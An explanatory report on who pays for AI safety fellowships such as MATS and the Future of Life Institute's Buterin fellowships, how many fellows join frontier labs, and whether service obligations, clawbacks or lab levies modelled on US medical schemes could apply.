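# Service obligations, clawbacks and industry levies for AI safety training that frontier labs draw on

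## Who pays to train AI safety researchers and where they go

An AI safety fellowship is a funded period of research or study that prepares people to work on reducing the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Some last ten weeks, while doctoral awards can run for five years. Charities pay for many of them. Many fellows then take jobs at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Funders and their critics disagree about whether this is a sensible use of charitable money and whether the fellows or their new employers should owe anything in return.

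MATS is the largest of these fellowships. A nonprofit called MATS Research runs it in Berkeley and London. It began in late 2021 with a pilot of about five people and had 631 alumni by the time it opened applications for winter 2027. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, according to MATS's analysis of its selection process, and roughly 120 received offers.

Each fellow works with a mentor, an established researcher who helps to choose a project and then supervises it. Many mentors are lab employees. The MATS announcement for winter 2027 lists mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, followed by nonprofits such as Redwood Research. A research manager on the MATS staff also checks in regularly, helps with stalled projects and gives career advice. The MATS guide for applicants describes two milestones in the twelve-week programme, a research plan and a poster that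 the fellow presents at a symposium. Reviewers judge both without knowing who produced them, and the mentor's endorsement also counts. Fellows who pass can stay for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and about three quarters of each cohort do.

MATS fellows are not employees. Ryan Kidd, the co-executive director of MATS, said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that a third party gives the fellows grants, while MATS provides housing, an office and mentors. The calls for applications contain no condition on where fellows work afterwards.

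### What one fellow costs

MATS published terms for three cohorts in 2026 and early 2027. The summer 2026 figures come from the call for that cohort, and the autumn figures come from the call in which MATS announced a move from two cohorts a year to three. "Compute" means paid use of processors and AI models. The table converts the monthly rates in the autumn and winter terms into totals for the whole programme.

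| Cohort | Length | Stipend | Compute ceiling | Stipend plus all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | $12,000 | $27,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | about $11,500 | about $18,400 | about $30,000 |
| Winter 2027, non-technical | 12 weeks | about $17,700 | about $22,100 | about $40,000 |
| Winter 2027, technical | 12 weeks | about $17,700 | about $44,200 | about $62,000 |

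These totals overstate compute spending. Fellows have to justify what they spend, and Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that most used far less than the $12,000 then on offer. The totals also leave out housing, meals and travel, which MATS covers but does not price in its calls.

A better guide is the $40,800 per additional fellow that Kidd quoted while raising money for the 2026 programmes. Subtracting the summer stipend and the full compute budget leaves $13,800 for twelve weeks of housing, food and travel, plus a share of the staff and offices. That is not much for three months in Berkeley or London, so the figure probably covers only the marginal cost of adding one person to an existing programme and leaves out most of the fixed costs. The winter 2027 stipend is about $2,700 higher than the summer one, so $40,000 to $45,000 is a fair estimate for a fellow who uses compute modestly. A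 technical fellow who spent up to the new ceiling would add about $32,000.

Kidd's figure is too small to include the extension, which is the biggest omission and accounts for around 60% of the time that fellows spend at MATS. The extension stipend is now $7,680 a month, or about $46,000 for six months and $92,000 for a year. If three quarters of fellows stay for at least six months, the average admitted fellow costs $75,000 to $80,000. A fellow who stays for the full year costs about $135,000. These sums still exclude compute during the extension, the work of sifting thousands of applications, the mentors' time, and any earlier fellowship that a charity funded for the same person.

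Most of the money comes from philanthropy, and the main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It recommended two grants totalling $2,321,550 for research projects in the winter 2024–25 cohort. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Foresight Institute and individual donors have also contributed. When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023.

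### Where fellows go

MATS most often quotes the figure that about 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety. A newer figure, covering everyone who finished before 2026, is 75%. The drop may mean little, since recent alumni have had less time to find jobs.

Both percentages include people who aren't in salaried posts. Kidd said in the interview that the 80% includes independent researchers who live on grants, some of them from Coefficient Giving itself. That group can be large. In the 2024 survey, 29% of respondents were doing alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend) independently, and another 49% were working or interning on alignment or on control (keeping AI systems safe even if they don't do what people intend). Funders continue to pay for alumni on grants, but not for those on a lab's payroll.

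The percentages also combine jobs that a funder might want to treat very differently. Some alumni do safety work at a lab, for example on Anthropic's alignment team. Some do other work at a lab, such as pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Many do safety work elsewhere, at nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, at universities, or in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A rule for all "lab jobs" would cover both alignment researchers and pretraining engineers, but limiting it to pretraining and similar work would not address most of the complaint about subsidy.

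MATS does not appear to have published how its alumni split between frontier labs and other employers. The closest figure is in one call for applications, where MATS counted more than 200 alumni at "Anthropic, GoogleDeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and more". That total combines three frontier labs with a government institute, a think tank and several independent safety organisations, so the labs' share could be small or most of it.

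There is better, though unquantified, evidence that the route to the labs is well used. In August 2025 a team lead at Anthropic, urging people to apply to the company's own fellowship, described that programme, alongside MATS, as probably the main recruiting pipeline for safety roles there. This suggests that Anthropic relies heavily on fellowships when it hires, but not what fraction of fellows it hires, since a small team could draw heavily on MATS while taking only a few people from each cohort. However, Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science group was tripling in size every year.

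In the 2024 survey, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, meaning making models more powerful. MATS later added a correction saying that three alumni who had completed the programme chose that category, but two answered too late to be included in the statistics. One of the three described the job as "Pretraining team at Anthropic", another as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and the third was building safety-related startups at an incubator. The survey reached 46% of the alumni it was meant to cover. People who have moved into capabilities work may be less willing than others to answer a questionnaire from a safety programme, so the true share could well be higher.

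The other figure comes from outside MATS. Christopher Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, compiled profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS, the governance fellowship GovAI, and ERA. When a reader asked how many worked at frontier labs, Clay put the share at 4.5%, or around 30 people, leaving out anyone who was explicitly on a lab's safety team. This figure can include people in policy, security and other roles as well as those working on capabilities. The share of fellows Clay found still working in AI safety was close to the share MATS reports. The method was rough. AI tools extracted the data, and Clay judged by eye, without a formal definition, who counted as working in safety. Clay asks readers to treat the results as directional.

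Of the 647 fellows in the same data, 139 had done at least one other fellowship, 72 of them after the programme in question. Clay doubts that this is efficient, but some people may need six months to change careers and take two fellowships to get that time. Either way, charitable funders can spend well over the cost of one MATS place to train one researcher.

The most recent survey, which drew 123 responses from MATS alumni in the third quarter of 2025, is the hardest to use. MATS warns that respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni, and suggests reading the survey as an upper bound on the programme's impact. The results include a "frontier lab" percentage for each cohort, between 50% and 100%, but don't clearly define it. In the most recent cohort, every respondent falls under "frontier lab" and 94% also fall under "AI safety org". These percentages are therefore not a reliable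 measure of the share of fellows who join labs.

Probably about three quarters of MATS alumni do safety work of some kind, if one accepts MATS's own classification. Across the nine fellowships, a few per cent of alumni appear to do non-safety work at labs. No one has published what share of the safety workers are at labs, and the size of any subsidy to the labs depends mostly on that figure.

Even a full breakdown would involve judgement, because the line between safety and capabilities is in dispute. Kidd thinks "all safety work is capabilities work". The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Researchers developed it in part to make models safer, but it also made them far more useful, which helped set off the commercial boom in chatbots. The alumnus who worked on "alignment and pretraining" would be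 hard to classify under any rule.

### The complaint and four responses

Critics of the present arrangement argue that charitable money for AI safety is limited, yet much of what it buys at a fellowship directly benefits some of the best-funded companies in the world. A charity finds a promising researcher, pays for three months or a year of training, and supplies a reference. A lab then hires the researcher without contributing to the cost.

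The sums give the complaint some force. Kidd guessed that a junior software engineer joining a frontier lab could earn around $350,000 a year, more than eight times the cost of an additional fellow in the twelve-week programme. Even a fellow who stays for the full extension costs less than five months of that salary. For every hundred fellows who go to labs, charities have spent at least $4 million, and nearer $8 million once extensions are included, which the labs could easily afford.

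Some of what they receive is closer to recruitment than to training. When MATS alumni were asked in 2025 how it had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, but 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Companies ordinarily pay recruiters for selection, introductions and references. Where the mentor works at a lab, the lab in effect watches a candidate work for twelve weeks at somebody else's expense, although it also gives up some of an employee's time.

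MATS also seems to regard a lab job as a normal next step. It recently launched a longer programme, a residency of six to 24 months for experienced researchers. MATS intends one of its tracks for people including "MATS alumni temporarily unable to join a frontier lab".

A harsher version of the complaint is that when fellows end up in pretraining or similar work, the charity has paid to speed up the technology whose dangers it wants to reduce. Clay estimates that this applies to at most 30 of 647 people. The subsidy complaint is milder but covers many more people, including those who do the safety research they trained for.

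Both versions assume that the charity's money made a difference to the lab, which is uncertain. Labs run their own fellowships and might expand them if the charities withdrew. Some fellows would have reached a lab without help. Many people in the field also think a capable safety researcher inside a lab is a success for the funder, whoever pays the salary.

Four responses are possible. A service obligation would require fellows to spend a set time in a qualifying job, most likely outside the labs, in return for their funding. A clawback would let fellows join a lab at once, but they would then have to pay the funder or a third party. Charging the labs would make the employer pay instead of the researcher, through a compulsory industry levy, a placement fee for each fellow hired, or voluntary co-funding of programmes that the labs don't run. The last option is to attach no conditions and let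 fellows go where they think they can do the most good.

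## Requiring a period of work outside the labs

Governments often pay for training on condition that the trainee then works for a time in a hard-to-fill job. The United States does this with doctors, cybersecurity students (through CyberCorps) and schoolteachers (through TEACH Grants). Under the same arrangement in AI safety, a charity would pay for a fellowship, and the fellow would then work for a year or two at a nonprofit, a university or a government institute before joining a lab.

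The argument for requiring work outside the labs is that a safety nonprofit can't match a lab that pays a junior engineer around $350,000. If training comes with no conditions, the nonprofit has to compete for each graduate on salary and will often lose, even when the charity that paid for the training thinks the nonprofit needs the researcher more. With a service obligation, the nonprofit doesn't have to outbid labs for a graduate's first year or two. The charity gets a definite amount of work for its money, and fellows agree to the terms before accepting any of it and are free to decline.

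Medicine has the most developed version of the argument. Bärnighausen and Bloom (2009), in *Designing financial-incentive programmes for return of medical service in underserved areas*, describe four ways such schemes can bring more health workers to areas that are short of them. They can redirect people who would have trained anyway, pay for people who couldn't otherwise have afforded to train, and keep people there longer than they would have chosen to stay. They can also make these areas more attractive to other health workers, because isolation and overwork drive doctors away, and both ease as colleagues arrive.

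Each of these has a plausible counterpart in AI safety. Redirection matters most for fellows whom a lab would hire straight away. The effect on colleagues could matter for small research groups, which may lose people partly because they are small. Five researchers who have all agreed to stay for a year might make others want to work in such a group.

Bärnighausen and Bloom see two further advantages. A contract creates a legal duty to serve, whereas better working conditions only make service more likely. And since only volunteers sign up, health workers have little reason to oppose the scheme. Compulsory service for a whole profession is more contentious. In 2008, a strike by medical students and doctors in the Indian state of Kerala forced the government to cut its planned rural service from three years to one. An AI safety obligation would also be voluntary, but only while comparable fellowships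 without one existed. If every large programme imposed one, newcomers without savings would have little choice.

The medical argument applies poorly to AI safety in one respect, which is pay. Bärnighausen and Bloom cite US research finding that doctors serving an obligation earned about as much as those without one. In many developing countries, private practice in the city pays far more, and they doubt that a payment that only makes up the difference will attract people there. A researcher choosing between a nonprofit and a frontier lab faces a pay gap much more like the one in developing countries.

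### Five designs

In *Financial incentives for return of service in underserved areas* (2009), Bärnighausen and Bloom reviewed 43 studies of medical programmes and found five designs. These differ mainly in when people commit, when they receive the money, and whether they can pay to be released from the obligation (a buyout).

| Design | When the person commits | When the money arrives | What the person owes | Buyout |
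|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service-requiring scholarship | Before training or early in it | During training | Service | Common, usually at a high price |
| Loan with service requirement | Before training or early in it | During training | Service and repayment | Common |
| Service-option loan | Before training or early in it | During training | Service or repayment | Built in |
| Loan repayment | After training | During service, often every few months | Service | Often unnecessary |
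| Direct incentive | After training | Usually at the start of service | Service | Common |

A service-requiring scholarship with a buyout looks almost the same as a service-option loan, because under either one a person can serve or pay. Managers of a service-option loan are equally happy with both outcomes, so they ask only for the loan back, but managers of a service-requiring scholarship want the service and usually charge more to people who don't serve.

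Buyout prices vary widely. Some of the programmes that Bärnighausen and Bloom reviewed required repayment of half the principal without interest. Others required all of it, with interest of 2% to 10%, and the most expensive charged double the principal or triple the loan plus interest. Of the 25 programmes for which they could calculate how many people served, only four had no buyout.

If a loan repayment scheme pays only after each period of work, people who leave stop receiving money and the funder has nothing to recover. That removes most of the difficulty of enforcement, which may help explain why the design is so popular. *Current Programs and Incentives to Overcome Rural Physician Shortages*, a 2023 review of US schemes, found 70 loan repayment programmes, more than of any other type, with commitments of one to nine years. Most were for fully licensed doctors.

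However, a charity that wants to turn physicists or software engineers into safety researchers has to pay for their training up front, so a fellowship with an obligation would have to be a scholarship or a loan. The charity could also reward service directly and separately, by topping up the salaries of researchers who take nonprofit jobs. Repaying student loans seems less promising. US medical students with more debt are more likely to join these schemes, and an AI researcher with a funded PhD may have little debt.

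### The National Health Service Corps

The largest US programme of this kind, the National Health Service Corps, placed about 30,000 clinicians in underserved areas between 1972 and 2009. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) runs it. The programme offers scholarships and loan repayment, and the penalty for breaking the contract differs between the two.

The National Health Service Corps scholarship pays tuition, fees and a monthly stipend for up to four years. HRSA's guidance for the 2025–26 school year, *National Health Service Corps Scholarship Program* (2025), requires scholars to do one year of full-time work for each school year of support, with a minimum of two years. They must work at an approved site in an area with a shortage of health professionals, and they may have to move anywhere in the country. The site confirms their hours every six months. Demand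 has still exceeded funding, which in the past has covered only about 10% of applications.

The U.S. Code's *National Health Service Corps Scholarship Program* section requires applicants to commit to service by submitting a signed contract with their application. Medical students then have to finish their degree and a residency before their service begins, and their plans can change during those several years.

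The penalties are in another section of the U.S. Code, *42 USC 254o*. Students who drop out have to repay what the government spent on them. Graduates who refuse to serve, or who leave before the end, owe much more:

A = 3Φ(t − s) / t

Here A is the debt, Φ is everything the government paid plus interest from the date of each payment, t is the number of months of service owed, and s is the number served. If Φ is $200,000 and the scholar owes four years, refusing to start would cost $600,000, leaving after two years would cost $300,000, and leaving with one month to go would cost $12,500. The debt is due within a year.

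Because repayment jumps from single to triple at graduation, a student who has changed plans would owe less by dropping out. Few people would abandon a medical degree for that reason, but a twelve-week fellowship is much easier to leave. If an AI safety programme copied the formula, a fellow with a lab offer in week ten could save a lot of money by not finishing.

Loan repayment is for clinicians who have already trained and have a job at an approved site. Under HRSA's fiscal 2026 guidance, the *National Health Service Corps Loan Repayment Program* offers up to $75,000 for two years of full-time primary care and up to $50,000 for dental or mental health care. Participants who leave early must return the payments they received for the period they did not serve, along with $7,500 for each month not served and interest from the date of the breach. They owe at least $31,000 in total.

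The table compares the two penalties for a $75,000 award and two years of service, leaving out interest.

| When the person leaves | Scholarship | Loan repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Before serving any time | $225,000 | $255,000 |
| After one year | $112,500 | $127,500 |
| With two months left | $18,750 | $31,000 |

At this size of award, the loan repayment penalty is slightly larger than the scholarship programme's triple repayment, at least before interest. For a $50,000 award the gap is wider, because the $7,500 monthly charge stays the same however little the government paid. The monthly charge reflects the loss of the clinician's work, while the scholarship penalty is a multiple of the original subsidy. A charity writing its own contract would have to choose between these approaches, and the choice matters most for short, cheap programmes, where even three times the subsidy may be a small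 sum.

The law treats leaving as a breach, so neither penalty is an ordinary buyout. The closest equivalent to a buyout at cost is a short cancellation period. Scholars can cancel the contract until 30 days before the end of the school year it covers, if they return all the money. HRSA expects to give loan repayment participants 60 days on similar terms. The government can also waive an obligation if service is impossible or would cause extreme hardship, and if enforcement would be unconscionable.

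The government has powers to collect these debts that a private charity lacks. It can garnish wages and keep tax refunds. If defaulters won't agree to repay, it can also exclude them from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes that many US clinicians depend on for income. More than 20 states can suspend a defaulter's professional licence. Defaulters can't discharge the debt in bankruptcy for at least seven years.

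Today the Corps relies much more on late commitment than on early commitment. HRSA expected to make about 180 new scholarship awards in fiscal 2025 and about 2,561 new loan repayment awards in fiscal 2026. It also has a hybrid for students in their last year of school, the *NHSC Students to Service Loan Repayment Program*, which pays up to $120,000 in return for at least three years of service. Participants know far more about their prospects than they did when they entered medical school, but they still commit before other employers can make them an offer.

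### Payback for medical researchers

AI researchers are more like the PhD students and postdocs supported by National Research Service Awards than like doctors who treat patients. The awards come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and postdocs who accept one take on a duty that NIH calls payback.

According to NIH's *11.4.2 Implementation*, each of the first 12 months of postdoctoral support creates a month of obligation, and each month after that cancels one. A postdoc who leaves after eight months owes eight months, one who leaves after 18 months owes six, and one who stays for two years owes nothing. Under the Health Service Corps scholarship, by contrast, more support means more service.

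Postdocs who leave still owing months of service have two years to start working them off. They can do health-related research or teaching for at least 20 hours a week, whoever pays them. NIH's *11.4.3 Payback*, the current rules, accepts work in "an academic, government, for-profit, or other environment", in the United States or abroad. NIH's *Ruth L. Kirschstein National Research Service Awards* (2008), a set of answers for award holders, also mentions private industry as an option. Those answers exclude patient care, so a postdoc could meet the obligation in a drug company's research laboratory but not by treating patients in a poor rural district.

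The penalty for refusing is mild. Under *42 USC 288*, recipients who do no qualifying work must repay the money in proportion to the months of service they still owe. For most awards, NIH reclaims only the stipend. The debt is not tripled, and recipients have three years to repay it with interest. Most eventually fulfill the obligation through service.

NIH aims to keep people in research, wherever they do it. *Payback Obligation*, a page from one of its institutes, says that postdocs who do at least two years of research "are more likely to pursue a research career". That is weak support for the rule, because people who already want a research career are also the ones who stay for a second year. The pattern could therefore be a selection effect rather than a result of the second year.

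PhD students used to owe payback too, according to an older edition of NIH's grants policy (NIH, 2001). Before August 1981, all support created an obligation, even for undergraduates. Congress then exempted undergraduates and waived the first 12 months for everyone else. In June 1993, the NIH Revitalization Act ended the obligation for new PhD awards and let postdocs meet theirs by staying on the award.

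NIH's history doesn't give Congress's reason for exempting PhD students, so any explanation is partly a guess. The old rule was a heavy burden on them. After the one-year waiver, a student with five years of support would have owed four years of research or teaching after the doctorate. The rule may also have achieved little, because most people with a PhD in a medical science probably go into research or teaching anyway, and research in industry counted. The government would have had to track thousands of them for years to confirm that they were working in their field.

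NIH's loan repayment programmes, which pay off researchers' debts after training, are stricter about who funds the research. They require at least two years of research with non-profit support at a qualifying institution, or a job at NIH itself, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2023). Researchers can't count the same period towards both this requirement and the looser one that applies when NIH pays for their training.

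### What an AI safety obligation could look like

No AI safety programme appears to impose a service obligation, and no one appears to have published a proposal for one. The medical schemes suggest the terms a contract would have to settle, and the costs of a MATS fellowship give a rough idea of the sums involved.

The length of service is hard to set. Requiring a month of service for each month of support would be easy to defend, but a twelve-week fellowship would then carry only about three months of service. Few employers would want a researcher for so short a time, much of which might be spent learning the job. The Corps deals with this by requiring at least two years. But two years of restricted work for twelve weeks of training would be a very poor exchange for anyone with a lab offer, and the two years would feel even longer in a field that changes as fast as AI.

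It would make more sense to attach the obligation to the extension that most MATS fellows take. The extension accounts for most of the cost, and a fellow who stayed for a full year could reasonably owe a year. Before committing to the extension, fellows would have tried the work and have a fair idea of their prospects, much as medical students do in their final year. Those who did only the first twelve weeks would owe nothing, so the programme could still attract people who were unsure about a career in safety.

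Under a month-for-month rule, a doctoral award would commit a student to working outside the labs for up to five years after the PhD. But the student will already have spent most of the award period doing university research, which is the kind of work the obligation is meant to secure. A funder could follow NIH and count the doctorate itself as the service.

The purpose of a service obligation depends on which jobs qualify. If safety research counted wherever it took place, as health research does for NIH, a fellow could go straight to Anthropic's alignment team and still fulfil the obligation. It would then affect only people who moved into capabilities work or left the field. About three quarters of MATS alumni would already meet it, and the complaint that charities subsidise the labs would remain.

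A rule that excluded the frontier labs would answer that complaint, and it would be simpler to apply because no one would have to decide whether a project counted as safety work. But it would also treat an alignment researcher at a lab as a defaulter while accepting a less useful job elsewhere. The funder could keep a list of approved employers, as the Corps does, but would have to update it constantly as new organisations appeared. Independent research would be especially awkward because it often depends on grants from the same charities, so a funder that counted it might pay for both the training and the service.

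The contract would also have to cover fellows who want to serve but can't find a qualifying job. The Corps can help place its scholars at approved sites across the country, but a charity has no such network. It would need to give fellows plenty of time to look, and release anyone who still had no qualifying job after a serious attempt.

The price of the buyout would depend on whether the funder mainly wanted its money back or wanted the researcher to work outside the labs. A funder who wanted the money could ask for the cost of the training and spend it on someone else. This would be a service-option loan. The twelve-week programme costs $40,000 to $45,000, which a researcher could repay with about six or seven weeks of the salary that Kidd guessed a lab might pay.

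To keep researchers out of the labs, the buyout would have to exceed the pay they gave up by serving. Suppose a qualifying job pays $200,000 and a lab pays $350,000, so a year of service costs a fellow $150,000. The stipend for a year-long extension is about $92,000. If the buyout equalled the stipend, a fellow who cared only about money would pay it and leave. At three times the stipend, about $276,000, the same fellow would serve. For the twelve-week programme, even a buyout of triple the cost would be only about $130,000, too low to enforce a full year.

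These sums assume that the fellow pays. A lab that wanted someone badly enough could cover the buyout with a signing bonus, and even $276,000 is less than a year of the salary it would offer. The charity would get back about twice what it spent on the fellow, but the nonprofit would still lose the researcher.

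## Making fellows who join labs give up part of their pay

A lab can cover a fixed buyout with one signing bonus, but it is harder to compensate someone who has promised to give away a share of everything they earn, because the promise also applies to the bonus. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, includes such a promise in its Vitalik Buterin Fellowships. No other AI safety fellowship appears to have a similar condition.

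The fellowships pay for research on reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanent damage on a similar scale. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, students receive tuition, fees and a $40,000 annual stipend for five years. The institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* lists $80,000 a year for postdocs, and the University at Albany's *The Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety* gives a maximum term of three years. Both fellowships also provide a $10,000 fund for travel, computing and similar expenses.

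Anyone who wins one of these awards has to confirm a short statement. Fellows acknowledge the institute's view that moving from the fellowship to certain AI companies is "a net negative for humanity". They also agree that if they take a job at such a company within two years of completing the fellowship, they will donate half of their gross pay each month, including half of any bonuses and stock options, to a charity that both they and the institute accept.

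A company is covered if it is "racing to build AGI/ASI" and "not pushing for strong binding AI regulation". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, means AI far beyond human ability. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

The condition applies even to jobs on a safety team, so a fellow who continues the same research at Anthropic owes the same share of pay as one hired there to train larger models. Universities, nonprofits, government bodies and banks are exempt. Unlike a service obligation, the condition doesn't require anyone to do safety work.

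### The institute's reasons

The Future of Life Institute says it aims for a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". A researcher who hopes for a lab job has a reason not to offend the labs, and one who owns shares in a lab gains when the company grows. Either incentive could affect how the researcher judges a model's dangers or whether they speak up for regulation.

The fellowship pages don't explain why lab work would do net harm. The closest explanation comes from Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) divides the field into two camps. People in Camp A think superintelligence is inevitable, so it is better if their own company or country builds it first, and they tend to favour voluntary commitments. People in Camp B think nobody should race to build it, and they want binding standards like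 those for medicines, which companies can't sell until independent experts have approved them. The two tests in the clause closely match this division.

If Camp B is right, a safety researcher who joins a lab may be strengthening a company that shouldn't be racing at all. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, an essay by someone outside the institute, describes several ways this could happen. Alignment techniques can make a model easier to turn into a product, and research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. A reputation for safety also helps a lab recruit idealistic people to its other teams. Managers can reassign safety researchers to work they never agreed to do, and long hours among equally well-paid colleagues may weaken the researchers' judgement.

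Some people who replied to Tegmark argued the opposite. One reader wanted to seek global coordination while also investing in safety in case the race continues, and thought a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop on its own. Anyone who agrees would want good safety researchers inside the labs. The disagreement is largely about whether one more safety researcher does more to make a lab's models safe or to help the lab compete. The answer could differ between an alignment team and a team that studies how models fail, but the clause treats both the same.

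The evidence on conflicts of interest in this exchange is thin, consisting of two people's impressions. Tegmark reports that someone at a leading company wanted to sign a 2025 statement against building superintelligence but feared for his career. A commenter from OpenAI disagreed with the statement but encouraged colleagues who supported it to sign, and didn't believe they would suffer for it. Tegmark also cautions that it would be too simple to predict someone's camp from who funds them.

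Even if the conflict is serious, the clause only reduces it. A fellow at a lab would still keep half the salary and half the stock, and have a job to lose. A fellow planning to wait two years before joining would have as much reason as before to stay on good terms with the labs. Donated stock could also create a new conflict, because a charity that kept the shares would benefit from the lab's growth.

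The best argument for the clause is probably its effect during the fellowship. If moving straight to a lab would cost fellows half their pay, they are more likely to plan a career elsewhere, and fellows with such plans can criticise the labs more freely.

### When the clause began and whom it covers

The institute doesn't say when it added the clause. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021) described the first round and didn't mention any such condition. *AI Existential Safety Fellowships*, mmfli's call for applications on the Effective Altruism Forum in autumn 2023, didn't mention one either. The clause is on the institute's pages for the most recent round, which closed in November 2025 for PhD students and in January 2026 for postdocs.

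The clause therefore probably dates from after the 2023 call, but summaries are weak evidence, since the University at Albany's notice for the latest postdoctoral round also leaves it out. The present wording, at least, can't be as old as the fellowships, because it names xAI, which launched in 2023.

If the clause was added after the 2023 call, it covers very few people. The Future of Life Institute lists 17 technical PhD fellows and four postdocs, and only five of them, all PhD fellows, belong to the classes of 2025 and 2026. A student who began a five-year award in 2025 would finish in about 2030, and the two-year window would run until about 2032. Some could finish earlier, since the fellowship also accepts people partway through a PhD.

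No one appears to have reported making a donation under the clause. At least two fellows from the class of 2022 have gone to labs the institute names. MATS's *Johannes Treutlein* profile lists him as working at Anthropic since 2024, on testing alignment methods, and its *Erik Jenner* profile dates his move to Google DeepMind's safety team to February 2025. Both won their fellowships before the 2023 call, and there is no sign that either agreed to the clause, but their careers show that the situation it addresses does occur. Both went into safety work, which the institute considers harmful at these companies but MATS would count as a success.

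The clause itself seems to have had almost no public discussion. Neither Tegmark's post nor the replies mention it. Vitalik Buterin, after whom the fellowships are named, has distanced himself from the institute's wider politics. He gave it part of a large gift of cryptocurrency in 2021, and in March 2026 he publicly set out where his approach to AI risk differs from the institute's, according to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires?*. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* reported him saying that the donation didn't mean he agreed with the institute's current political stance, and that big political campaigns on AI safety could lead to authoritarian outcomes or a global backlash. He wasn't commenting on the clause, although one of its tests is whether a company supports the kind of regulation the institute campaigns for.

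The Future of Life Institute isn't taking applications for any of its three fellowships in autumn 2026. Its *Fellowships* notice describes this as a pause to "reflect on the program and reassess its direction for the future" and gives no date for reopening. One of the three, described in the institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*, offers the same money as the technical PhD award, but its page contains no donation clause. A governance fellow could apparently join a lab's policy team and keep the whole salary.

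### What the wording leaves open

The biggest gap is that the wording sets no end date for the donations. The two-year limit determines only whether a new job triggers them. On the most literal reading, they might continue for as long as the fellow works at that company. A more lenient reading would end them two years after the fellowship.

The difference is large. Suppose a fellow could earn $350,000 at a lab, Kidd's guess for a junior engineer, or $200,000 at a nonprofit. The table shows what the fellow would keep over four years, before tax and assuming no pay rises.

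| Choice | Kept over four years |
|---|---|
| Join the lab at once, donate for all four years | $700,000 |
| Join the lab at once, donate for two years | $1,050,000 |
| Work at the nonprofit for two years, then join the lab | $1,100,000 |

If the donations lasted two years, the fellow would lose only $50,000 by joining immediately, and many people would accept that to start sooner. If the donations were open-ended, the loss would be $400,000. In that case, anyone who expected to spend at least four years at a lab would do better to wait, however much the lab paid, because two years of full pay later would make up for four years of half pay now.

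Fellows can avoid the clause completely by waiting two years to join a lab. A fellow who joins OpenAI a day before the two years are up owes half of each month's pay, but would owe nothing by joining two days later. The clause may therefore mostly delay moves to labs by two years. That could still be useful to the institute, since some people who spend two years elsewhere will want to stay, but others could spend the time at a company that has nothing to do with AI safety.

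Fellows might also avoid the clause by leaving early. The two years start when a fellow completes the fellowship, so a student who left for a lab in the third year of a PhD might never trigger it. The institute would presumably object that this defeats the clause's purpose, but the wording doesn't address it. Early moves happen. Treutlein was at Anthropic within about two years of winning a fellowship that can run for five. It is also unclear whether an internship during the PhD counts as a job. A fellow who joined one lab within two years of completing the fellowship and moved to another in the third year might also argue that the second job was exempt.

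It's also unclear which companies will count. The five names come after the word "including", so others can be covered too, and the two tests depend on what a company is doing at the time. A lab that began campaigning for strict regulation might drop off the list. The institute doesn't explain who decides, or whether a company is judged on its position on the day the fellow starts or throughout the job. Someone who begins a PhD in 2026 may not take a job until 2031, and by then the leading labs could be different companies with different policies.

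"Strong" regulation is also undefined. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill, now law, that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The institute still lists Anthropic, so supporting a duty to disclose evidently isn't enough. If Tegmark's comparison with medicines is the standard, a company would have to support requiring approval before a model is released.

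The choice of charity affects how much the clause costs a fellow. A fellow who already gives away a tenth of their income could redirect that money and lose only another 40%. Some Anthropic employees have voluntarily pledged half of their stock to charity, so the clause would mainly cost people like them half of their salary. The clause doesn't cover what happens if the fellow and the institute can't agree on a charity. It also includes no penalty for refusing to pay, and a court might not uphold the promise.

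### How much a fellow would give

Half of a $350,000 salary is $175,000 a year, or about $14,600 a month. That would put about four people a year through MATS's twelve-week programme, if the fellow and the institute chose a charity that paid for such training. Researchers with a doctorate often earn more than junior engineers, and much of the difference is stock, so the table includes a second case in which the fellow gets $350,000 in cash and $350,000 in stock that keeps its value. The table shows when total donations would exceed the value of the award, assuming PhD tuition of $50,000 a year and excluding the research fund.

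| Award | Value | Total pay of $350,000 | Total pay of $700,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoc, one year | $80,000 | 6th month | 3rd month |
| Postdoc, three years | $240,000 | 17th month | 9th month |
| PhD, stipend only | $200,000 | 14th month | 7th month |
| PhD, stipend and tuition | $450,000 | 31st month | 16th month |

Every $10,000 of research money would add about three weeks at the lower salary. Tuition matters much more, and it varies so widely between universities that the last row is only a rough guide.

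Within a few years, the donations would exceed the triple repayment that the National Health Service Corps demands from scholars who refuse to serve. A former one-year postdoc earning $350,000 at a lab would have donated triple the stipend in the 17th month, and a former PhD fellow on the same salary would have done so after about three and a half years. A Buterin fellow may have to keep donating after that point, whereas a scholar who has repaid the Corps owes nothing more.

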